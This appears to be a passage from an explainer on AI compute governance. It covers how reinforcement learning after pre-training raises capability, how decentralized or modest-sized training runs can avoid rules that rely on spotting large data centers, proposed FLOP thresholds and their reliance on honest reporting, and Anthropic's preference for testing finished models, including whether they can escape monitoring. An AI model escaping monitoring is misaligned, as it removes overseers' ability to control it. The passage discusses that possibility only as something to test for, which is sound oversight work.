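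Refining a model with reinforcement learning after pre-training might be the quicker way to improve it. Anthropic's data show how much this can add even when pre-training performance doesn't change. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, which had done better in pre-training. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic's tests used different settings for different models, so small differences may mean little. Still, a scattered group could download a model's weights and do only the refinement. It would need good problems and reliable ways to score the answers, which may be harder to obtain than the chips.

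### Rules that depend on finding large sites

Epoch AI thinks governments can regulate training fairly easily while it takes place in a few huge data centers, or in somewhat smaller ones joined by dedicated fiber. But rules that depend on finding large sites can't reach models small enough to train on a scattered network over the internet. The largest such models are currently about the scale of Covenant-72B, which hardly anyone would consider dangerous in 2026.

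Kaplan's figure is a more immediate problem for such rules than anything the internet projects have done. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days and its chips average 30% of their rated speed, as Epoch AI assumes for frontier sites. It would need

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 19,500 H100e

That is a little over 1% of Colossus 2. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, these chips would draw about 16 megawatts, too little for satellites to monitor reliably. One fairly ordinary data center could do the training without DiLoCo.

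This covers only the final training run. Developers also need chips for experiments, so a company trying to advance the frontier will probably remain very conspicuous. Someone who already knew Anthropic's methods could follow with much less hardware, which makes those methods more important to protect.

Some safety proposals assume that dangerous AI requires large clusters, which governments could monitor. backslashN's example is Plan A, under which developers would share their algorithms publicly while governments monitored every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier training needs less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause under the plan couldn't last as long. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and guessed that a model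 as good as the first Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the best new methods. These are guesses by outsiders, but that compute requirement is the number a monitoring agency would most need to know.

Legislators can respond by lowering their thresholds. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, an AI safety bill, it treated 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the higher threshold could miss capable models. He expects the lower one to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. V4-Pro's pre-training would still fall just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

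A threshold on total training compute has an advantage over a search for large buildings because it can apply to a run however many sites take part. Google couldn't avoid it just by using four regions. It could also apply to internet projects if the law made the organizer responsible. Covenant AI and Pluralis are both companies that recruited participants publicly and published detailed reports, so a regulator could have learned about their runs from the announcements. Both runs would have needed approval under the much stricter limits in the MIRI draft treaty.

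But a threshold depends on developers reporting their compute honestly, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. Anthropic says the public estimates for Claude were generally too high. Developers normally keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing them had a downside.

Another option is to examine the models themselves. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pre-training, and wait at each limit until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026) welcomed the idea but objected that this measure ignores reinforcement learning. He also warned that limiting only pre-training could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which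 has its own risks. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the company's AI research they carry out. Independent evaluators would check the results from inside the company. This approach would work equally well whether a model was trained at one site or 23, provided the developer let the evaluators in.
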